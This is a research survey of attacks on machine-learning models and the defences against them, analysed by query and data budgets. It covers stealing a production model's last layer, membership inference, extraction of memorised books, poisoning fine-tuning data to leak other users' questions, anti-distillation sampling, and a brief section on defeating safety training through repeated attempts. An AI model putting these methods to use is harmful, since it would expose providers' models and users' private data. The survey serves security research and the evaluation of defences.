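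Several other hardness assumptions were refuted in 2026. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Its refutation doesn't by itself disprove the assumption that noisy parity is hard. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and researchers already had a faster-than-exponential method for noisy parity.

No break of noisy parity appears to have been published as of early December 2026, but the direct evidence predates the October refutation. In June, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) described the hardness of noisy parity as a foundational assumption in cryptography. In September, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed a polynomial-time solution as an open question.

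Later work concerns learning with errors, a related problem that uses arithmetic with larger numbers instead of bits. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026) still treats that problem as hard. At the end of that month, a group of cryptographers reported in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found a much faster attack on some structured versions of the problem. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no better attacks on the mainstream systems for ordinary computers.

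If someone found a fast way to solve noisy parity, the query algorithms would still work, but the main obstacle to learning from samples alone would disappear. An attacker who could only collect samples might then be much better off than the theory now suggests.

### Do real language models have this structure?

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a similar regularity in modern language models, even though these are not hidden Markov models. The regularity is in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They built tables of logits from many open models, using up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, and showed that combinations of relatively few basic rows approximated each table well. The approximation was almost equally good at every table size, which suggests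 that it would also hold for tables too large to build.

Golowich and colleagues then used the regularity to generate text. They expressed the row for one prompt as a combination of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, and produced a coherent continuation of the first prompt by querying the model only on the others. An attacker would first have to find the right combination, but the result suggests that a nonsensical prompt can reveal more about a model's useful behaviour than one would expect from its wording. They note that the method might also get around filters that inspect prompts.

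*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turned the observation into a learning guarantee. The learner can send any sequence of tokens and see the logits for the next token. It builds a copy from a small set of beginnings and test continuations, then compares the copy with the original on text the original generated. When the copy gets a continuation wrong, the learner adds that continuation to the test set and starts again. With d basic rows, the learner restarts only about d times at each position in the sequence (ignoring logarithmic factors), because each failure adds one of only d possible directions that the earlier tests missed.

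The learner needs logits because samples almost never show rare tokens. Two models may choose the same token almost every time and still give very different scores to the alternatives. Combining rows can magnify those differences until the resulting texts differ. Choosing the sequences also matters, because a model with only two basic rows can represent noisy parity.

The guarantee applies only if the approximation error falls as fast as 1/d^C, where d is the number of basic rows and C is some large constant. In OLMo2-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues measured a rate of about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, going from 5 basic rows to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rows. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With 4,000 basic rows, it produced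 readable but clumsy sentences. The theorem is an advance over work on hidden Markov models, but its guarantee doesn't cover today's language models at the measured rate.

### How did researchers recover a production model's last layer?

Algebra has worked against real services when the target was a small part of the model. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) attacks text classifiers made from a public BERT model and a private final layer. An attacker can run the public part to compute the vector x that enters the final layer. That layer computes Ax + b, so each answer gives linear equations for the unknown numbers in A and b. Because x has 768 numbers, about 769 varied inputs are enough in principle to solve for A and b.

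In practice, up to 1,536 queries produced copies that agreed with the original every time, and random strings worked as well as real sentences. This held only if the provider had left the public part unchanged. When the provider had trained that part further, the attacker's equations were only approximately right. On sentiment classification, a copy made with 1,821 queries then had agreement about ten points lower than one trained on 67,349 queries by Krishna and colleagues' method. The choice of inputs also mattered, because copies made with random strings matched the original better on other random strings than on real sentences.

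Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, managed without a public part. A language model's last layer turns a hidden vector of h numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix W:

scores = W × hidden vector.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Suppose the hidden vector has h = 2 entries and the vocabulary has l = 5 tokens. Every list of five scores is then a multiple of W's first column plus a multiple of its second. Two prompts normally give two independent lists, and the list from any third prompt is a combination of those two. If an attacker stacks enough lists into a table, the table's rank is h, the width of the model's hidden layer.

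Rounding errors blur the result, so the attacker measures how much each independent direction contributes and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the largest drop came at 2,047. The method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The attacker can recover W from the same table, but only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

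The attack needs no data because the equation holds for every prompt. Distillation depends on informative prompts, but in this attack random prompts work as well as any others, provided they produce new hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues could therefore generate as many prompts as they needed.

It did need many calls. OpenAI's interface showed the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, an option named logit bias. By combining these features, the researchers could recover four scores per call. OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so recovering W should take about

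1,024 × 50,000 / 4 = 12.8 million calls.

Carlini and colleagues report recovering the last layer with fewer than 20 million calls, at a cost of $4. Finding only the width took fewer than two million calls and cost $1, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than 1,024 tokens. For babbage, which was twice as wide, recovering the layer cost $12 and finding the width cost $2. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it. OpenAI had approved the work and confirmed the widths.

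The attack recovered a small part of the model, without the abilities that come from the rest of it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, whose calculations are nonlinear.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack would have been cheaper if OpenAI had not stopped showing log probabilities for prompt tokens in 2023. Carlini and colleagues proposed removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or not allowing it together with log probabilities. Hiding the log probabilities alone would not have stopped them, because their best attack without log probabilities still worked, though it needed 3.7 calls per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. Removing logit bias would have stopped all of their attacks on hosted models, which relied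 on it.

### Which assumptions do real interfaces break?

Golowich and colleagues' theorem assumes an interface that returns the full list of logits after any sequence. In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that offered this, and many providers have since restricted log probabilities further. Liu and Moitra's algorithm needs only sampled text, which every hosted model returns in some form. But it assumes that the probabilities themselves have low rank, and the published measurements are of logits.

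Both algorithms also let the learner choose any opening text and have the model continue it. If a provider doesn't allow prefills, the attacker can put the opening text in an ordinary prompt, but the model then treats it as the user's words and may respond differently. The theory assumes that every answer comes unaltered from one fixed model, but providers summarise reasoning, filter answers and update their models.

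"Polynomially many" calls can also be far too many. Suppose an algorithm needed only as many calls as the product of 4,000 basic rows, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a sequence length of 1,000, which is 400 billion. If the average prompt had 500 tokens, the input alone would cost about $2 billion at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens. The theorems guarantee only that the number of calls grows as some fixed power of these quantities, so it could be much larger.

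The guarantees also measure success on text that the original model tends to produce by itself. If text about clinical trials makes up 0.5% of that output, a copy can be within 1% of the original overall and still get all of that text wrong. The attacker could aim for a closer match, which would take more calls, or find some prompts about clinical trials.

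## Which limit binds attacks that do not copy the model?

Attackers who don't want a copy of the model may want an input it gets wrong, evidence that a certain document was in its training data, or the document's text. They also need calls and data, but "data" means something different in each attack, so whether calls or data run out first also varies. At one extreme, recovering a model's last layer can take millions of calls and needs no data.

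### A map of what attackers have

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by the resources each one assumes. All of them look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The taxonomy has four dimensions:

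- Interactive access is the ability to send queries and adjust later ones in the light of the answers.
- Feedback is what the service returns, which may be a bare label, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label.
- Data quality is how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the kind of data the target was trained on (not at all, partly or completely).
- Data quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model of its own.

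Feedback is part of the interface profile, P. Interactive access resembles the query budget, Q, but the taxonomy records only whether the attacker can query, not how often. The difference is larger for data, because D counts only suitable prompts, while Suya and colleagues rate quality and quantity separately, which allows for an attacker with a lot of poorly matched data.

None of the 164 attacks assumed that kind of attacker, although Suya and colleagues consider it perhaps the most realistic one. Someone attacking a private medical classifier can download millions of everyday photographs but may find very few suitable scans. Most commercial services return scores for a few top labels, but the survey found only one attack designed for this setting, published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2018. Suya and colleagues adapted a newer method that clearly beat it. But an attack that used only the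 labels and ignored the scores did even better at most query budgets, so nobody had yet found a good use for the extra feedback. The survey ends in 2023, and later work may have filled some of these gaps.

### Inputs that cause errors

An attacker who looks for an adversarial example by querying needs very little data, often just the picture it wants to alter. Each query is an altered version of that picture. The attacker can compare scores before and after each small change, as Truong and colleagues did, to find out which changes make the wrong label more likely.

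A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take at least that many queries for a single complete estimate of the slopes. Ilyas and colleagues, among others, instead changed many numbers at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate from far fewer queries. Later attacks searched at random for changes that helped, without estimating slopes.

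The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on the feedback the attacker gets from the model. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, attackers who see every score have near-perfect success, while the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time. An attacker who gets only labels will therefore usually run out of queries before succeeding.

A transfer attack searches on a local model, so it needs no queries to the target beyond the final one. The attacker alters a picture until the local model makes the intended mistake, then sends it to the target, which may make the same mistake. The local model must resemble the target, and the attacker can either train it on similar data or download it. Data quality usually limits this kind of attack.

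An attacker that can't query the target also needs a way to decide when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that success against the local models reached 100% almost immediately, while success against the target kept rising. One attack's success rate against the target went from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. But against a target trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps. Without queries, the attacker has no reliable way to tell which case it faces.

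Combining transfer with query search saves many calls. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four local models and had it try transfer first, then use a query search only on the images where transfer failed.

| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query search alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| Earlier method guided by the local models | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then query search | 100% | 117 |

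The local models replaced about 95% of the queries. Most of this reduction presumably came from pictures on which transfer worked immediately, so it would be smaller for a target that resembled the local models less. The attacker is using data in place of queries, since somebody had to collect suitable pictures to train the local models, even if the attacker only had to download the trained models.

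### Was this record in the training data?

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. An author might use it to find out whether a company trained on their book, and someone else might use it to learn that a named patient's notes were in a hospital's data. The attacker needs the candidate text, so the attack can't reveal records they don't already have. They usually also need comparison texts, because a model may predict an ordinary text well even if it wasn't trained on it.

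The number of calls an attacker needs depends on what the interface returns. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can see the model's score for each token from those who see only generated text, which is typical of commercial services. One call can be enough if it returns scores for the whole text. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) assumes access to token scores from both the target and a reference model, which helps to separate memorisation from ordinary predictability.

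Without scores, the attacker has to estimate them by resampling. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, give the model the beginning of the candidate text, collect M guesses at the next word, and measure how closely the guesses match the real one. They repeat this for every word and average the logarithms of the estimated probabilities. They do the whole thing three times: with the text alone (L_alone), after seven texts known to be outside the training data (L_out), and after seven known to be in it (L_in). The final score is

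(L_out − L_in) / L_alone.

It tends to be higher for texts that were in the training data, because unfamiliar text in front of them lowers their probability more.

A text of 25 words takes 25 × 3 × M samples. With M = 100, which the researchers used on most open models, that is 7,500 samples. They cut M to 10 on hosted models to limit the cost, which means 750 samples per text, or 180,000 for a test set of 240 such texts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of texts from outside the training data, the attack identified 67.3% of the training texts for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

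#### Fourteen texts that calls can't replace

The fourteen comparison texts matter more in this attack than the number of calls. Niu and colleagues varied these texts on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 100 samples for every word. The table gives the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Comparison texts | Result |
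|---|---|
| Fourteen, correctly labelled | 0.85 |
| Two of the fourteen mislabelled | 0.80 |
| Six of the fourteen mislabelled | 0.49 |
| Correctly labelled, but from GitHub instead of Wikipedia | 0.57 |
| Invented texts | 0.75 |
| None | 0.59 |

With six wrong labels, the attacker made just as many calls and learned nothing. More samples improved the attack, but the gains levelled off after about 70 per word, so further calls couldn't have made up for bad comparison texts. An attacker therefore needs very few texts but has to know whether the model was trained on them. Outsiders can seldom be certain of this for a hosted model, because providers rarely publish their training data. Invented texts can be used instead, but they make the attack somewhat less accurate.

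Researchers usually get round this by assuming that old Wikipedia articles were in the training data and that articles written after the model's cut-off were not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this assumption can be. Its attack gives the model the first half of a text, collects 50 to 100 continuations, and measures how much wording they share with the real second half. On the same scale, the attack scored 0.83 for GPT-4o when comparing articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024. The score fell to 0.55 when the two groups were old and new versions of the same articles, and so covered the same topics.

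Much of the first score probably came from telling old topics from new ones. The second test may give too low a score for GPT-4o, because the model's training data ran to late 2023 and may already have included much of the wording in an article last edited in 2024. LLaMA-65B, an open model from early 2023, scored about 0.64 on both tests. Niu and colleagues tested the hosted models on a newer benchmark in the same Wikipedia series, so the 67.3% for GPT-5-Chat may also partly reflect a difference in dates.

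Hallinan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of continuations, so an attacker who sees only text will notice the query limit before the data limit. But whether the result means anything depends on the comparison data.

### How many calls does it take to recover memorised text?

An attacker who wants the model to reproduce its training data may need only a short piece of text as a prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a way to measure such extraction by the number of calls it takes, since a passage that doesn't appear on the first try may appear on the thousandth. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied the measure to books and described an attacker who can send the same prompt any number of times.

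By the formula for retries, an attacker whose calls each produce the passage with a small probability p needs

n ≈ 3/p

calls to have a 95% chance of success. In the earlier examples p was 25% or more, but the probability of an exact 50-token passage can be almost zero.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculated these probabilities for whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They gave it 50 tokens of a book and computed how likely it was to continue with the next 50. To decide which probabilities showed memorisation, they compared each book with one the same author published after the model was trained. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an attacker making 100,000 calls for each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences.

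The least likely of the memorised passages had probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, so recovering one would take about 3 × 10²¹ calls. At a thousand calls a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Even with a budget of 100,000 calls per passage, a book divided into 3,000 passages could take up to 300 million calls.

This measurement assumes that the attacker has the 50 tokens before each passage. That suits a publisher checking its own book, but not someone who wants to read a text they don't have. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested hosted models with much less text, usually the first sentence or two of a book. Each later call asked the model to continue from what it had written so far. In the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book and Grok 3 reproduced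 70.3%, counting only long, nearly exact passages in the right order. The researchers didn't have to bypass safeguards on either model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested unusually favourable cases, mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, so both providers have had time to change their systems. One short extract was enough data whenever the attack worked, and a second might have helped a little in the failed attempts. But no attacker can recover a passage that the model never memorised, whatever their budget.

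#### Knowing that the text is real

An attacker who doesn't have the original text must also work out which outputs are memorised and which are only plausible. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a common approach: generate a large amount of text, then use membership tests to pick out the likely training data. Generating the text takes many calls, and the tests again require comparison data.

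Short matches are particularly unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the later ones, which it could hardly have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore no better than successful guesses. For 50-token completions, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match among the later passages was text the model had probably seen before.

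The number of comparison passages also limits how strong a claim anyone can make. If N passages from outside the training data go through the same test, the probability that an unseen text would score as high as the candidate is at most about

(1 + number of comparison passages scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

Even if no comparison passage scores as high as the candidate, 99 of them can't bring the false-positive rate below 1%, and a rate of 0.1% takes 999. Querying the model more about the candidate doesn't change this. The need for comparison passages matters most to a publisher in court, whereas a thief looking for passwords can check them by trying them.

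### When the attacker helps to write the training data

Some companies fine-tune a model on examples that users contribute, so an attacker can contribute examples that train the model to leak other users' data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 malicious examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The malicious examples taught the model to associate the name of a topic with questions like those in its training set. After training, the attacker asked for questions on a fixed list of topics and counted how many of the other users' questions came back almost word for word.

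This is one of the few experiments on leaks that varied the number of calls while keeping the attacker's inputs the same. The attacker recovered 3.99% of the questions with an average of 50 calls per topic, 6.48% with 100, and 19.31% with 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 calls roughly tripled the number of questions recovered, but each one took more than three times as many calls. The list included 215 maths topics, so 1,000 calls per topic means at least 215,000 calls to recover about 970 questions.

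After each round, the attacker dropped the topics that seemed least productive, judging by how predictable the resulting questions were to a separate local model. At 100 calls per topic, this recovered slightly more than an even split of calls, 6.48% compared with 5.93%. Because the list of topics was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether adding topics would have helped more than adding calls. At 100 calls, prompts based on topics worked better than prompts based on common opening words, which recovered 5.24%.

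The number of malicious examples is another limit, which neither Q nor D includes. Doubling the examples to 200 raised the recovery rate at 100 calls per topic from 6.48% to 8.12%. With no examples, the rate was 1.84%. Attackers can't add more examples after training ends, but they can keep making calls for as long as the provider allows.

The 19.31% figure is for one model and one dataset, and it depends on how the company trains the model. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict the users' questions as well as the answers. Many developers train only on the answers. When Furukawa and Oprea did so, far fewer questions leaked almost word for word, and the malicious examples added little to that number.

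The stolen questions also help an attacker copy the model, because they are in-distribution prompts, which Shafran and colleagues found to be the most valuable thing an attacker can have. Furukawa and Oprea sent recovered questions back to the fine-tuned model and trained a student on the replies. The student scored 31.0 on a measure of how closely answers match the wording of reference answers, compared with 24.0 before training and 32.5 for the target. They chose the recovered questions that most resembled the real ones, which an attacker without the originals couldn't do, but the experiment still shows how a data-limited attacker could use spare calls to get prompts that suit the target. The malicious examples added little, since the student scored 30.3 with questions recovered without them.

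### Getting past safety training

People who try to make a model give answers that its safety training should prevent need hardly any data, because they already know what they want to ask. They mainly need many attempts, since each one adds to the chance of success. Ahmed and colleagues found that repetition eventually worked on some hosted models. The chance per attempt varies greatly between models and may be close to zero for a well-protected one. A provider that notices repeated attempts can also close the account, so attackers may run out of accounts long before they run out of money for calls.

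The table sets out what each attack uses up.

| Attack | What a query is | What the data is | What usually runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example, by querying | One altered input | The input to alter | Calls, especially if only labels come back |
| Adversarial example, by transfer | The final input only | Data or models similar to the target's | Well-matched data |
| Membership test, with token scores | One scoring of a text | Candidate and comparison texts | Comparison texts |
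| Membership test, from text only | One sampled continuation | Candidate and comparison texts | Calls, then reliable comparison texts |
| Recovering memorised text | One attempt at a passage | A short extract to start from | Calls |
| Recovering fine-tuning data after poisoning | One request on a topic | Topics and planted examples | Calls, once training is over |
| Getting past safety training | One attempt | The request itself | Attempts before a ban |

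## How do the two budgets change the verdict on a defence?

A provider that can't tell attackers from ordinary customers can still try to make its answers less useful for training. Researchers usually judge such a defence by training a student model on the altered answers and measuring how much worse it does. The result depends on how many calls they allow the attacker and what they let it do with the replies. The verdict on antidistillation sampling, which produced the garbled output in Libon and colleagues' experiments, can change considerably with these choices.

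### How does antidistillation sampling work?

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting those probabilities so that the text stays plausible for the teacher model but harms a student model trained on it.

The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. For every candidate token, it estimates how much the proxy's error on a chosen task, such as maths, would grow if the proxy took a small training step towards writing that token. If Δ is this estimate, the provider draws the next token with probability proportional to

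exp(log p / τ + λ × Δ),

where p is the teacher's own probability for the token and τ is the temperature, the ordinary setting for how random the choice is. The strength of the defence is λ. At λ = 0, the teacher samples as usual.

Suppose, as an invented example with τ = 1, that the teacher gives a sensible next word a probability of 90% and an odd one 10%, and that Δ is 0 for the sensible word and 20 for the odd one. At λ = 0.1, the odd word's weight grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. At λ = 0.2, it rises to 86%. If the sensible word had started at 99%, λ = 0.1 would have raised the odd word only from 1% to 7%. The defence therefore changes the text most where no single word has nearly all of the teacher's probability.

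Computing Δ directly would take a trial training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, and the provider would have to repeat this at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, Δ depends only on how far two directions in the proxy's weights line up: the direction that makes the token more likely and the direction that makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider can therefore make one slightly worsened copy of the proxy in advance and compare the two versions:

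Δ ≈ [log p(token, worsened proxy) − log p(token, proxy)] / ε,

where ε is the size of the change. A token scores highly if a model that had become worse at maths would be more likely to write it. Each new token then takes two passes through the proxy, which give Δ for the whole vocabulary at once.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the proxy and the student came from different families. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also degrades the teacher's answers. Raising the temperature made the student less accurate than it was before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to about 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect while the teacher still scored 70%.

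### What happens with one call per prompt?

Libon and colleagues kept the same three models and used 5,231 school maths problems from GSM8K. They concentrated on defence strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, which meant its accuracy dropped by up to about 20 percentage points. At the top of that range, the student's accuracy in the original evaluation fell by roughly 40%, leaving it worse than before distillation. The attacker in that evaluation sent each problem once and trained on the replies as they arrived.

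Libon and colleagues first left both budgets at 5,231 and let the attacker clean up the replies. Antidistillation sampling often produces long runs of repeated nonsense, which a simple program can remove. Students trained on the cleaned replies did much better than expected from the original evaluation, and they beat the undistilled student at every defence strength in the range. With a more thorough clean-up, the student lost about one point of accuracy for every point the teacher lost, so the defence hurt honest users about as much as attackers.

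Removing whole answers with wrong results helped only slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that wrong answers can train a student nearly as well as right ones. Using some of the 5,231 calls for retries also made little difference. Almost all the improvement came from local computing, which this scheme does not count against the attacker.

### What do extra calls buy?

The researchers then raised Q in steps from D to 4D, or from 5,231 calls to 20,924. The attacker retried each wrong answer up to twice and, if calls remained after the last problem, started again from the first. Student accuracy rose steadily with Q. At the three weakest of the five strengths, a student trained with 2D calls was almost as accurate as one trained on ordinary answers.

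Extra calls helped the attacker less at defence strengths beyond the 70% limit. At the strongest setting they made almost no difference, because retries seldom produced a usable answer. Customers would also seldom get usable answers, so a provider could hardly sell access to such a model.

Replacing wrong answers helped when discarding them did not, perhaps because discarding an answer also removes its prompt from the training set, while a successful retry keeps it. A correct answer from a defended teacher is probably also less garbled than a wrong one, so the student gets cleaner reasoning as well as the right result.

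Libon and colleagues say that changing one number, Q, can turn an estimated student loss of 40% into one of a few percent. This overstates the effect of Q, because part of the difference comes from data cleaning, which the attacker in the 40% estimate didn't do.

### One more input option

The interface can change while Q and D stay the same. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with prefilling, which lets the user write the start of the model's answer. Prefilling a single ordinary word raised student accuracy by about five percentage points at every value of Q. At the larger budgets, these students nearly matched students trained on ordinary answers at every strength.

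As in the worked example, prefilling helps because the teacher is more certain about what comes next once an answer has a plausible first word, so the defence changes the teacher's most likely choice less often. Prefilling increased the share of correct answers most when the defence was set to moderate strengths. It added little at the weakest strength because most answers were already clean.

This gain requires no extra calls or prompts. A provider can prevent it by not offering prefills, though users would lose a useful feature. A test without prefills therefore can't show that antidistillation sampling would protect a provider that allows them.

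### How many calls does an honest user need?

Any fixed value of Q is somewhat arbitrary, so Libon and colleagues also derived one from the harm the defence does to customers. An honest user who gets a bad answer will ask again. They argue that an attacker using the same interface has no reason to accept a tighter limit. Their matched-utility budget is

Q = D × (average number of calls needed for a correct answer).

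If the teacher were right 70% of the time on every problem, a correct answer would take 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 calls on average, and the budget for 5,231 problems would be about 7,470 calls. The real average is higher because hard problems take many more tries. A stronger defence spoils more answers, so it gives the attacker a larger budget.

At the higher strengths within the 70% limit, this budget almost restored the student's accuracy. Libon and colleagues interpolated this result from the values of Q they tested, so it is less certain than their direct measurements.

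The average also leaves out the hardest problems, because it covers only those the teacher solved within 16 tries. In the main range, that was over 90% of them. Suppose that 92% of problems take 1.5 calls on average and the user gives up on the other 8% after 16. Counting the failures raises the average from 1.5 calls to about 2.7. At the much stronger setting where a third of the problems went unsolved, the average was more than four calls per problem even without counting the failures.

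#### Is the matched-utility budget fair?

This budget assumes that honest users can tell when an answer is wrong. The attacker in these experiments could check answers against GSM8K's published ones, but most people who ask a maths question don't have the answer and may believe a wrong one. A programmer who can run tests fits this assumption better. The budget is therefore better as a measure of how much the defence harms customers than as a prediction of how often they will retry.

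It also does what an ordinary customer does, but with an unusually large number of prompts. At 1.5 calls per problem, a customer with 50 problems needs 75 calls, while the attacker needs about 7,850. A provider could allow the first and block the second, but the original evaluation assumed that the provider would let through 5,231 calls. If the defence works only when the provider stops the next 2,600, it provides little protection of its own.

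The matched-utility budget is a fair minimum test. A provider that expects its customers to retry bad answers should expect attackers to do the same. Passing the test doesn't prove that a defence works, since someone trying to copy a valuable model may be willing to pay for far more retries than a customer would.

### Getting more from the same answers

An attacker can also recover much of the lost accuracy by giving some answers more weight in training. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested this without giving the attacker any extra calls or prompts. They estimate an answer's value by asking whether a training step on it would reduce the student's error on a separate set of problems. Each answer then gets a weight proportional to

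exp(η × value).

At η = 0 all answers count equally, and at higher η the most valuable ones dominate. The formula comes from treating distillation as a game between the student and the provider. The student puts more weight on valuable answers but must stay close to the data it received, while the provider makes those answers less likely but must stay close to the teacher's normal output. The provider's best response multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−λ × value), and antidistillation sampling approximates this rule.

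Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defence, product of experts. It draws tokens in proportion to

(teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ,

which favours text that a weaker model would also find likely. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Equal" and "weighted" refer to how the student treats the answers, and the last column is the time needed to generate them compared with the ordinary teacher.

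| Test and defence | Teacher | Student, equal | Student, weighted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On both tests, weighting recovered roughly three quarters of the accuracy the student lost to antidistillation sampling. On GSM8K, it also removed that defence's lead over product of experts, and the remaining difference between the two is small enough to be chance. Product of experts then looks like the better choice, because it is faster and a language model judge rated its reasoning easier to check.

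The weighting needs data that neither budget includes. To estimate an answer's value, the attacker must measure the student's error on problems with good solutions. Allouah and colleagues held out 2,246 GSM8K problems, in addition to the 5,238 they used for training. An attacker with few suitable problems might have none to spare.

Allouah and colleagues also tried discarding answers with obvious defects. This improved the student by less than three points against antidistillation sampling, and weighting beat it by almost 16 points. The gain from discarding was much smaller than the one Libon and colleagues got from cleaning, probably because Libon and colleagues removed only the bad passages from each answer, while Allouah and colleagues threw out the whole answer.

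#### Training after distillation

Most evaluations stop once the student has learned from the teacher's answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) continued training the student with rewards for correct answers. They tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level.

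After distillation, the students trained on defended answers were weaker. After reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on ordinary answers. They also did better than a student that received only reinforcement learning, so they had still learned something useful from the altered answers. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very poorly.

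The extra training reused the same questions and needed no more calls to the teacher, but it did need computing power and answers that a program could check. The student had only half a billion parameters and the teacher 1.5 billion, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that a serious attacker would use.

### What do tests of other defences assume?

Jiang tested nine versions of simpler defences, including paraphrasing answers, replacing up to 30% of them with wrong ones and limiting their length. The attacker sent each prompt once and did no cleaning. Of the 27 results across three benchmarks, only one showed substantial protection, when the provider removed the working from its answers and the student's maths score collapsed.

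When the provider removed the working, the teacher's own maths accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, because the teacher used those steps to reach its answers. The student's programming score did not fall. Extra calls would probably help an attacker less here than against antidistillation sampling, because every reply lacks the same information.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite the teacher's finished answers. The rewriting model keeps the final result but makes the reasoning less useful for training. To find good instructions for this model, they repeatedly trained proxy students on the rewritten answers and kept the instructions that harmed the students most. Their best version reduced student accuracy by up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose, because the rewriting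 model corrected some of its mistakes.

Ma and colleagues' attacker copies a single teacher, gets one answer to each prompt and trains a student on the answers in the standard way. They also tested two attackers that adapt to the defence, one that paraphrases the rewritten answers and one that gives more weight to the key reasoning steps. Both ended up with worse students than an attacker that did neither. Ma and colleagues didn't report a test with repeated calls.

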